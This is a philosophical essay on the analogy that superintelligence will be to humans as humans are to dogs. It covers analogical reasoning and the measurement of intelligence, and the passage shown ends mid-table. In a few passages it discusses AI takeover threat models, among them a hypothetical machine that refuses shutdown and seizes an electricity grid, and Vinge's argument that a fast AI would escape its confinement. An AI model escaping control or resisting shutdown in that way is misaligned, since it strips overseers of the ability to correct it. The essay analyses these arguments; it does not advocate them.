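# Reasoning from dogs to humans to superintelligence: when analogies across levels of intelligence hold and when they fail

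## The comparison and the conclusions drawn from it

Superintelligence usually means a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. No one has observed one, and people often describe it by saying that it will be to humans as humans are to dogs. Some writers use mice, chimpanzees or ants instead of dogs. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison in an interview for *Omni* magazine, Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987). He pictured a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans."

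An argument of this kind is a proportional analogy, which has the form "A is to B as B is to C" and is used to learn something about C. Anyone with a dog can observe the lower step, from dog to human, but nobody can observe the upper step, from human to superintelligence, so its description has to come from the analogy. If 2 is to 6 as 6 is to an unknown number, that number is 18, because the lower pair fixes a ratio of three that carries over. With minds, people usually carry over a relation instead of a ratio, for example that the dog cannot follow the human's plans, or that the human holds the leash and decides whether the dog sees a vet. Humans also change roles, from the abler party in the lower step to the less able one in the upper.

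The comparison is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter dated 13 June 1863 that he signed "Cellarius" and sent to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He observed that machinery was improving far faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

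Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented a version of this comparison at a NASA symposium in 1993. He contrasted animals and humans mostly by how fast they solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, while humans can imagine what would happen if they acted differently and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. On what would happen a month or two after that, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to", and he pointed to the rise of humankind.

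The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), used the comparison more precisely, to define a term. He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and from AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses a separate argument, from the statistician I. J. Good, to address whether AI++ will ever exist. Good argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design one better than itself, and so on. Chalmers acknowledges that his definition assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems.

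Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned to animals in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) because nobody has experience of minds above the top of the human range. Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees lack complex structured language, use rudimentary tools or none, plan only a little way ahead and reason abstractly very little. Neither slowness nor a lack of cooperation fully explains these limits, and an elephant's brain probably has more raw computing power than a person's. Bostrom describes a "quality superintelligence" as a mind whose thinking is at least as superior to human thinking as human thinking is to that of these animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, notes that he also compares people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. Some people, for instance, cannot recognize a simple tune though their minds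 are otherwise normal. Bostrom invites the reader to imagine that there are other mental abilities that no human has ever had.

Chalmers and Bostrom use the comparison to define a term, while Shannon and Butler use it to predict how humans will fare. The prediction needs support that the definition does not, because someone could agree to reserve the term AI++ for minds as far above Einstein as Einstein was above a mouse and still ask why such a mind would keep people as pets.

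### Intelligence, speed and quality

Comparing a dog, a person and a machine requires a definition of intelligence that applies to all three. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) reviewed existing definitions and found that they commonly involved an agent acting in an environment, its success at some goal, and its ability to adapt when the goal or environment changes. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It does not mention learning or understanding because, in their view, an agent must already have both to succeed so widely.

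In *Universal Intelligence*, a longer paper of the same year, Legg and Hutter explain that they wanted something abstract enough to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. A test built around one species' senses or habits does not work across that range. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses. Memory and arithmetic, which people once took for hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. A tester also cannot tell a dog what a puzzle is for and has to steer it with food. Legg and Hutter extended this use of rewards to machines and defined success, for any agent, by the reward it collects.

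Philosophers still use nearly the same definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes intelligence as using information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide variety of environments, though it denies that this can be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices. The paper also quotes the definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book, which is essentially the one at the head of this section. That definition requires a large margin over humans in almost every domain, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays.

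A mind can exceed another in speed, by doing the same thinking faster, or in quality, by doing thinking that the other could not do at any speed. Bostrom illustrates speed with a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He also describes a collective form, in which many lesser minds working together can bring more thinking to a problem without any one of them thinking better. Vinge also distinguished speed from quality. He called a merely faster human-like mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever arrive at human insight.

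Programs can get faster without having any thought that a human could not have had. Chalmers illustrates this with a forecast that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 1996 and later gave up. Suppose programs do the work of speeding up the computers they run on, and each doubling of speed takes them two years as they experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Physics would stop the process somewhere, but the programs could become enormously faster before then.

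Authors disagree about whether greater speed alone makes a mind more intelligent. Bostrom counts a sufficiently fast human-like mind as one form of superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone adds no intelligence, so by his definition a sped-up copy of even the most intelligent human would not reach AI+. The dog comparison fits differences in the quality of intelligence much better than differences in speed, because dogs and humans differ in more than how fast they think.

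As of late 2026, no public AI system meets the definition of superintelligence. METR, an organization that tests AI models, charts the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Influential forecasts based on this chart predict superintelligence soon. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate what AI can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter real-world tasks than the forecasts imply.

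### Five conclusions

People who accept the comparison usually draw one or more of five conclusions from it, each based on a different feature of the step from dogs to humans.

1. There is room far above human ability. Dogs and humans differ enormously, and it would be a coincidence, the thought runs, if the scale ended just where humans happen to stand. The distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible is the headroom on that task. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the physical limits. Bostrom points to hardware: by the figures in *Superintelligence 5*, a machine's components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster.

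2. AI will pass through the human range quickly. The human range is the spread of ability between the least and the most able humans. If the gap between a dog and a person dwarfs the gap between any two people, a system that has climbed the first should not need long for the second, an idea that Yudkowsky drew as a chart with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. In Chalmers's vocabulary the upper part of this climb is the step from AI to AI+. He allows decades for it and thinks a guess of years would not be unreasonable.

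3. Humans could not understand a superintelligence. A dog at a solicitor's office is not short of information about the will. It has no way of grasping what a will is, and patient explanation would not help. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, whose trade is to imagine what technology will do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" where greater minds than theirs would take over.

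4. Humans could not control it. The machine that Good described would no more be humankind's tool, Vinge wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Bostrom's best-known version concerns gorillas. Their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, runs the description of the book on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on the machine. The same passage mentions one advantage that humans have, which is that they make the first move.

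5. It would treat humans as humans treat animals. People mean very different things by this, since humans pamper dogs, eat sheep and drain marshes without a thought for the frogs. Butler expected kindness. Machines would need people to build, feed and repair them, and would look after them as a farmer looks after stock. Vinge, asking how bad the new era could get, told his readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals, and imagined minds equal to a human's working as components inside larger ones, some of them on nothing but signal processing.

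Granting the first claim in this list, that there is room above human ability, does not establish the rest. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outdoes every person at virtually everything, but only after sixty years of slow improvement from the level of an average adult. There was room above human ability, but the machine did not cross the human range quickly. Suppose next that it designs drugs that work, and that no chemist can see why even after years of study. The chemists do not understand the machine, but they still control it. They choose which diseases it works on, test each drug on animals and then on volunteers before anyone sells it, and switch the machine off at night. Suppose finally that one night the machine stays on and takes over the electricity grid. Humans have then lost control, but whether the machine will nurse them, ignore them or clear them out of the way still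 depends on its goals and on whether it needs them.

A reader may doubt the middle of this story, suspecting that such a capable machine would never have let anyone switch it off. That may be right, but it is a separate claim about how intelligence turns into power and needs its own argument.

Someone could also expect to lose control of a superintelligence while believing that humans could in principle understand all of it. Vinge's argument against confining a superintelligence doesn't rely on its being incomprehensible. He asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he says, the prisoner would surely find a way out. The prisoner and the masters have the same kind of mind, and given long enough the masters could follow every step of the escape. Butler expected the machines to rule kindly, but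 he still ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine of every sort.

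## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

People reach each of the five conclusions by arguing from the lower step to the upper one. Philosophers have studied such inferences since Aristotle. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the standard form. A source S resembles a target T in some known respects, and S has a further feature Q. So T plausibly has Q too, or something like it.

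In an argument from analogy, the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, and how strongly they support it varies widely. Engineers can work out the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785. He noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them too.

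### Links across and links within

The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. For Mars, Reid's argument looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

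Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect the features within one column, such as one feature causing another. Reid's argument has four good horizontal matches but almost no vertical relations, since he had no account of how a moon or a daily rotation would help produce life. Jupiter has all four features but no solid surface to live on. The argument would still be poor even if microbes were found on Mars. John Stuart Mill dismissed it because people knew so little about other properties of the planets that might matter. The logician Susan Stebbing was less critical, and found it suggestive because Reid's conclusion was so modest.

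The chemist Joseph Priestley did much better with a single similarity. He knew in 1769 that a charged hollow sphere has no electrical influence on anything inside it. Newton had shown that a hollow shell of uniform density also exerts no gravitational pull on anything inside it, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the shell is twice as far from some point inside it in one direction as in the opposite one, the same cone of view takes in four times as much shell on the far side, but each bit pulls only a quarter as hard, so the two pulls cancel. They would not cancel if gravity weakened any faster or slower with distance. Priestley suggested that electrical force also weakens with the square of the distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb confirmed this by measurement in the 1780s.

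John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between source and target the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, and the conclusion is that the target shares one of them. The negative analogy between gravity and electricity includes the fact that masses only attract, while charges also repel. This difference doesn't weaken Priestley's argument, because repulsive forces cancel in the same way as attractive ones.

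Reid cited more similarities but had the worse argument, so counting similarities cannot be the right test. Mill came close to proposing that test when he held that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they share any other is nine in ten. But there is no correct way to count properties, and the person making the argument decides which ones to list. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed how badly counting can go wrong. "Has the same color as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical properties. For example, if one swan matches a second in color and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for congruent line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

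A vertical relation in the source doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science Norton collects cases where scientists had such a relation and still went wrong. Heat moves from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and a fluid flows because it is a substance. Scientists therefore believed that heat was also a substance, one that could not be created or destroyed, until James Joule and others showed that work turns into heat. Sound and water waves travel because a medium carries them, so physicists supposed that an "ether" carried light, an idea that lost support after Einstein. Careful people thought these analogies were strong, so a warning against weak analogies would not have helped them.

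### Three accounts of what does the work

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, even if the things themselves are unalike. According to her structure-mapping theory, people match the relations in two cases and pair the objects by their roles. They then take what is connected to the matched relations in one case, the source, and infer that it also holds in the other, the target. For example, someone who compares the atom with the solar system matches the nucleus to the sun and the electron to a planet, and ignores the sun's heat and color. The sun attracts the planet and is much heavier than it, and together these facts cause the planet to orbit. People prefer to carry over relations that are connected in this way by a higher-order relation, such as cause.

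This helps explain why the dog comparison comes so easily. People asked to complete "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" tend to choose "fox", because a fox is related to a wolf roughly as a donkey is to a horse. The same procedure gives an answer for "dog is to human as human is to", whether or not anything that fits the answer exists.

Structure mapping is a limited test of an analogy's strength because it compares the shape of the relations and ignores whether a feature helps or hinders the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a modern version of Reid's argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes despite the cold, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But the warmer planet was probably the better place for life, because cold hinders life. Gentner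 herself treats the conclusions copied from one case to the other as candidates, which people must then check against what they know about the target.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, starts from the vertical relation instead. On his "articulation model", a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship in the source that is capable of generalizing. This relationship may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a strong statistical correlation. Stating it identifies the critical factors, which are the features of the source that the relationship depends on. At least one critical factor must be known to hold in the target, and none may be known to be missing there.

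*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length. In the proof for rectangles, the sides are *x* and *y*, and the fixed perimeter means that *x* + *y* equals some constant *c*, so the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). Calculus shows that this is greatest when *x* = *c*/2, which makes the sides equal. The critical factors in this proof are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the theorem about maximum values. Boxes have counterparts of all of these, and their third dimension doesn't remove anything the proof needs. The conjecture about cubes is therefore worth pursuing, and it is true.

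Norton doubts that any general test of this sort can succeed. In his view, an analogical inference is good because of a particular fact that covers both source and target, which he calls the fact of analogy. *Analogy* (Norton, 2011) illustrates this with Galileo, who saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later joined it. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain tops before the plains. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and used geometry to estimate that the highest was about four miles tall. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, Galileo didn't need Earth as the source. He could have used a head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

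Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but he objects that people often discover the fact of analogy only at the end of their reasoning and could not have started from it. For example, people can see that the conjecture about cubes is promising without knowing the general theorem about boxes in any number of dimensions. His other example is an analogy that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists noticed that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, supposed that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. By Norton's standard they had no warrant for the analogy, because they had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, but Bartha thinks the idea was still reasonable to try.

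Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts much of this as a description of how scientists find good analogies, but says he was writing about what justifies them. A physicist can rely on a fact of analogy without being able to state it, just as people can reason validly without having studied logic. But the fact must be true. Atoms do not produce light the way tuning forks produce sound, so the inference was a fallacy, and Norton accepts his theory's implication that it was unwarranted.

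Norton and Bartha largely answer different questions, and both questions matter for superintelligence. If Norton is right, the dog comparison already is or is not a good argument for a given conclusion, depending on a fact nobody has established. On Bartha's model, the comparison can be worth investigating further before anyone knows that fact. Both would tell an investigator to look for much the same thing, a general truth about weaker and stronger minds. Anyone who found one could apply it to superintelligence directly, without the comparison to dogs.

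### The comparison in Hesse's table

For the dog comparison, each column describes a pair. The dog's counterpart is the human, and the human's counterpart is the superintelligence.

| | Dog and human (source) | Human and superintelligence (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The human far outperforms the dog at almost every cognitive task | The superintelligence far outperforms the human at almost every cognitive task, by definition |
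| Negative analogy | Dogs did not make humans | Humans would make the superintelligence, or the machines that make it |
| | Dogs have no language or science | Humans have both |
| | Dogs made no plans for dealing with humans | Humans can plan for a superintelligence before it exists |
| | Both are mammals, with many needs in common | The machine need not eat, sleep or raise young |
| Conclusion 1 | Abilities far above a dog's exist | Abilities far above a human's are possible |
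| Conclusion 2 | The gap dwarfs the gap between any two people | AI will pass through the human range quickly |
| Conclusion 3 | The dog cannot understand the human's plans | The human could not understand the superintelligence's |
| Conclusion 4 | The human controls the dog | The human could not control the superintelligence |
| Conclusion 5 | The human keeps, uses or ignores animals as it suits humans | The superintelligence would do the same with humans |

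The table does not show the vertical relations. One way to find them is to use an idea from Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, which the Stanford entry explains with used cars. Suppose that a car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history. Then the buyer can infer a car's value from the value of any other car that matches it on all six. People who argue from dogs to superintelligence often write as if the outcome depended only on the size of the gap in intelligence. If it also depends on who made whom, or on whether the weaker party can talk, then the relationship between dogs and humans differs from the one between humans and superintelligence in a way that matters, and the result for dogs does not settle the result for humans.

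The analogy with dogs supports there being room far above human ability only if dogs fall short of what is possible for a reason that also applies to humans. A good candidate is that natural selection shaped both species to survive and reproduce, and had no tendency to push either to the limit of what a mind can do. This link is more secure than the others because the differences in the table have little bearing on it. It fails for tasks that humans can already do perfectly. A dog can't play noughts and crosses, but a superintelligence could play it no better than an attentive child, who can already play perfectly.

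The conclusion about speed assumes that a steadily improving system will cross a short stretch of the intelligence scale sooner than a long one. The comparison between dogs and humans contains no example of this, because no dog has ever reached human-level intelligence. It gives at most a distance, and only if gaps in intelligence have sizes that can be compared. The conclusion also assumes that the steps separating animals from people are the ones that are hard for machines.

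Dogs cannot understand human plans, and by analogy humans might not understand a superintelligence's plans. The analogy supports this conclusion only if dogs fail because of the size of the intelligence gap. They may instead fail because they lack a particular ability, such as language, that humans already have. Similarly, the analogy supports the conclusion that a superintelligence could control humans only if humans control dogs because they are more intelligent. But humans also have hands, and they have bred dogs for obedience for thousands of years. If these advantages explain most of human control over dogs, a superintelligence would need some equivalent of them.

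Humans treat dogs and sheep very differently, so a gap in intelligence doesn't determine how the stronger party treats the weaker, and the last conclusion doesn't follow from the gap alone. For the analogy to support it, the link between the stronger party's motives and its conduct must carry over from humans to the machine, and there must be some reason to think the machine's motives will resemble human ones. The comparison gives no such reason, because the only motives it draws on are human.

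### Humans in two roles, and a target nobody has seen

In most analogies, the source and target have no members in common. Here humans belong to both, as the more intelligent party in the comparison with dogs and the less intelligent party in the comparison with a superintelligence. This limits which explanations can carry over. Suppose that dogs cannot understand a will because they lack language. Humans have language, so this explanation gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could understand things humans cannot. An argument for that conclusion needs a different explanation, based either on the gap itself (the dog has much less of something than the human) or on some further capacity that humans lack and a superintelligence would have. Bostrom appeals to a further capacity. He may be right that humans lack one, but the comparison with dogs is not evidence for any particular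 capacity.

The target is also missing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann saw that a new compound made mice curve their tails into an S, as only morphine was known to do, and guessed that it might also relieve pain. Researchers could then test the compound on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people, and it worked. Archaeologists cannot observe the ancient potters of Peru, but they can examine their pots, some of which have marks on the neck like those that potters in the region now use to tell their work apart in a shared kiln. Researchers have no superintelligence to test and nothing made by one to examine. The human half of the target pair is familiar, and today's AI systems may be early relatives of the other half, but the only entry in the positive analogy is true by definition. Someone who calls a machine superintelligent has stipulated that it outperforms humans, not observed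 that it resembles them in any other way. Mill's objection to Reid, that too much was unknown, applies even more strongly here.

Analogy can still be appropriate when no target exists yet. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, Easwaran notes that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Superintelligence is one such area.

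Finally, the inference extends past every known case, and no one has seen whether links that hold up to the human level also hold above it. Engineers have met the same problem with the Reynolds analogy, which they use to estimate how fast a moving fluid loses heat from how much friction slows it. According to Norton, it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for smooth flow and for liquids, limits that engineers found by measurement. Extrapolation can be safe when people know why a relation holds, as with the proof about rectangles, but a relation they have only observed may fail outside the range they have observed.

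Adding more animals does not help as much as it seems to. According to logic textbooks, several analogies pointing the same way are stronger than one, and writers on superintelligence have used many animals besides dogs. But humans are the stronger party in every pair. If humans dominate other animals for some reason peculiar to humans, all the examples share the same flaw. Pairs of nonhuman animals would be better evidence, but people who make the comparison rarely mention any.

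### Worth investigating or probable

The Stanford entry distinguishes two senses in which a conclusion can be plausible. It can mean that the conclusion has some degree of probability, or that it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation, which involves no number. For example, the smell of smoke is a good reason to check the kitchen for a fire, even if burnt toast is much more likely.

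Many of the best analogies in science aimed only to show that a hypothesis was worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attract electricity in the laboratory, and he wanted to know whether they also attract lightning. He thought it probable, but ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with animal breeding, together with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection likely "in some very slight degree". He considered that enough reason to test the idea against a large number of facts.

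Bartha's two tests are meant for this sort of screening. The argument for the conclusion about control passes if the critical factor in the lower step is humans' greater intelligence, because a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than humans. It fails if the critical factors include the fact that dogs did not help make humans, because humans will help make the superintelligence. Nobody can yet say with confidence which factors are critical, so I would treat the conclusion as worth investigating rather than reject it at this stage.

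To turn the analogy into a probability, someone would have to gather cases in which one party was much more capable than another, without choosing them for their outcomes, and count how often the more capable party took control. They would then have to judge how far the differences in the table should move that figure. Until someone does this, a person who says "humans control dogs, so we will probably lose control of superintelligence" is treating a reason to investigate a danger as a forecast. That reason can still justify spending a great deal on the investigation if the harm would be large enough.

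### The case against AI risk analogies

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people who worry about AI rely far too much on analogies. He lists ten, including an alien species, a sorcerer's apprentice, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea or convey how someone pictures the future. But he objects that audiences take them as arguments and come away feeling that the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists.

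Barnett also thinks people choose these comparisons for the image they evoke. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. A defender of her comparison can answer that very few species have become tame. But people bred dogs for good behavior over many generations, unlike wild chimpanzees, and developers also select AI systems for good behavior. Both comparisons rest on a real similarity, but neither settles how an AI will behave.

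Writers have the same freedom with the dog comparison. One who expects humans to live comfortably under machines can choose dogs, and one who expects extinction can choose gorillas. They may not make this choice deliberately. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. So the first comparison a writer thinks of may come to mind because of surface resemblance rather than because it supports the conclusion.

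Barnett proposes replacing analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He says people who want to use past cases as evidence should search for all the relevant ones and work out how often the outcome occurred. David Manheim objected in a comment that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, so Barnett's own expectations also rest on informal judgment, though Barnett called them a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and added that people will always dispute which past cases are relevant. When an analogy is stated openly, critics can at least see its assumptions. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested offering a rival analogy alongside one's own and explaining which fits better.

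Barnett's objection is strongest against a comparison that states no vertical relation, because such a comparison contains no model. Someone who says "humans control dogs because they are more intelligent, and the same cause would operate between a superintelligence and humans" has a crude model, and others can look for evidence against it. Stating the relation answers his complaint about missing models, but answering his complaint about selection requires the wider search he recommends.

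Even a carefully chosen comparison can refute the claim that something is impossible, because a single example is enough. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests mentioning cigarettes to an optimist who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee shows it is logically possible for an AI to turn out badly despite a good upbringing, but he denies that it shows this is likely.

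The example of dogs refutes several general claims in this way. It shows that one mind can be permanently unable to follow another's plans, however patiently the other explains them, and that an animal can live under the control of one with weaker jaws. But someone who believes that humans in particular could understand any mind, given enough time, can accept all of this and reply that humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not. The example cannot show whether such a threshold exists, and the person who believes in it has to say what it is.

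## Whether gaps in intelligence can be measured and compared

Chalmers defines AI++ as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition assumes that the sizes of the two gaps can be compared. Most people would agree that a mouse is less intelligent than Einstein, and many would agree that a machine could be more intelligent than both. But we could agree on this ranking without knowing whether the machine would be slightly above Einstein or as far above him as he was above the mouse.

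### Order, differences and ratios

The usual way of classifying scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who asked in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) how much someone could change the numbers on a scale without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and any other ten numbers that rise in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit because the conversion only multiplies by one constant and adds another. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, and it can be converted only by multiplying by a constant, as when changing inches to centimeters. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford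 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because zero Celsius is not an absence of heat. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, the first object is only about 10% hotter.

Suppose that someone gives a dog, a human and a superintelligence the scores in the top row of this table.

| Dog, human, superintelligence | Lower step | Upper step |
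|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 32 | difference 6, ratio 4 | difference 24, ratio 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | difference 2, ratio 3 | difference 2, ratio 1.67 |
| 2, 8, 9 | difference 6, ratio 4 | difference 1, ratio 1.13 |

In the top row, the two steps have equal ratios, but the upper step is four times as large as the lower one when measured as a difference. The middle row gives the base-2 logarithm of each score, which is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach it. Here the differences are equal, but the ratios are not. The bottom row keeps the same order but makes the upper step very small. If intelligence can only be ranked, all three rows describe the same facts, and there is no basis for saying how large the upper step is in proportion to the lower one.

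Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, though he added that they try to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence because he thought people differ little from each other compared with how far they all are from zero, much as everyday temperatures vary little compared with their distance from absolute zero. A psychologist comparing schoolchildren can stay within that narrow range, but a comparison that runs from dogs to superintelligence extends beyond it.

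Statisticians have disputed the classification. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticize its use as a guide to designing statistical software. These objections don't help someone who has only a ranking and wants to compare two gaps.

An attribute can move up from one kind of scale to another. People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, then used the expansion of mercury to mark off equal intervals, and eventually found absolute zero. The physicist Norman Campbell held that fundamental measurement requires some way of adding things together. Two rods laid end to end are as long as both lengths combined, but two dogs together are not twice as intelligent as one. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require this kind of addition. The volume of a gas depends on both its temperature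 and its pressure, and if the volume varies with them in a regular enough way, scales for temperature and pressure can be constructed from the volumes alone. Success on a test likewise depends on both the person's ability and the question's difficulty, so someone might construct a real scale of ability from test results if the results were regular enough.

### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers's case for AI++, his term for AI far beyond human intelligence, relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system can design proportionately more intelligent systems. He concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

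Whether the thesis holds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose machines score 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each can build a machine twice as intelligent as itself but no better. The machine at 4 is twice as intelligent as the machine at 2, and the best machine it can build scores 8, twice the score of the best the other can build, so the thesis holds. In base-2 logarithms, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second machine still scores twice as much as the first, but the best machine it can build scores 3, only one and a half times the score of the best the first can build, so the thesis fails.

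Taking base-2 logarithms turns scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 into 1, 2, 3 and 4. The new scores still climb without limit, and the tenth machine can do exactly the same things as before. The choice of scale determines whether the climb looks like an explosion and whether a particular premise about it is true.

One of Chalmers's answers is to consider only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence reasonably well. This works better for comparing people with each other than for comparing Einstein with a mouse, because the intuitions about the gap between Einstein and a mouse are what needed support.

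His other answer is to do without intelligence altogether. He replaces it with some capacity G, such as programming ability, and asks how it relates to a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. G strictly tracks H, within some class of systems, if for any two systems *a* and *b* in the class,

H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*) whenever G(*a*) > G(*b*).

If programming ability strictly tracks scientific ability, a system with twice the programming ability must be at least twice as good at science. Loose tracking is a much weaker condition. G loosely tracks H if, for every level *y* of H, there is some level *x* of G such that any system with more than *x* of G has more than *y* of H. If scientific ability rose by one unit each time programming ability doubled, the tracking would be loose but not strict. Programming ability does not even loosely track skill at noughts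 and crosses, because no system can do better than perfect play, however well it programs.

Strict tracking compares ratios, so both capacities must be measured on ratio scales. Loose tracking needs only an ordering, because it requires only that enough G guarantees more H than any given system has. Loose tracking is enough for H, but Chalmers also requires G to be self-amplifying, which means that it strictly tracks the capacity to create systems with G. His repair therefore still needs a ratio scale, but for one specific ability instead of intelligence in general, and specific abilities are easier to measure.

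Whether any ability amplifies itself in this way is a separate question. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also doubts that the difference was small. Calling it small requires a scale of design ability, which neither Chalmers nor Thorstad has. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the "structure of intelligence space", and that he was disappointed no commentator had focused on them.

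### Five candidates

People have proposed many measures of mental ability. To support the comparison between dogs and superintelligence, a measure must put a dog, a human and an AI on one scale, and the distances between them must mean something.

| Measure | What its numbers compare | Dog | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | reward earned across all computable environments | in theory | in theory | in theory |
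| Elo rating | odds of winning at one game | no | yes | yes |
| Neuron count | number of brain cells | yes | yes | no |
| IQ | rank among people | no | yes | a score, but not a meaningful rank |
| Time horizon | how long humans need for the tasks completed | no | yes | yes, on tasks that humans can finish |

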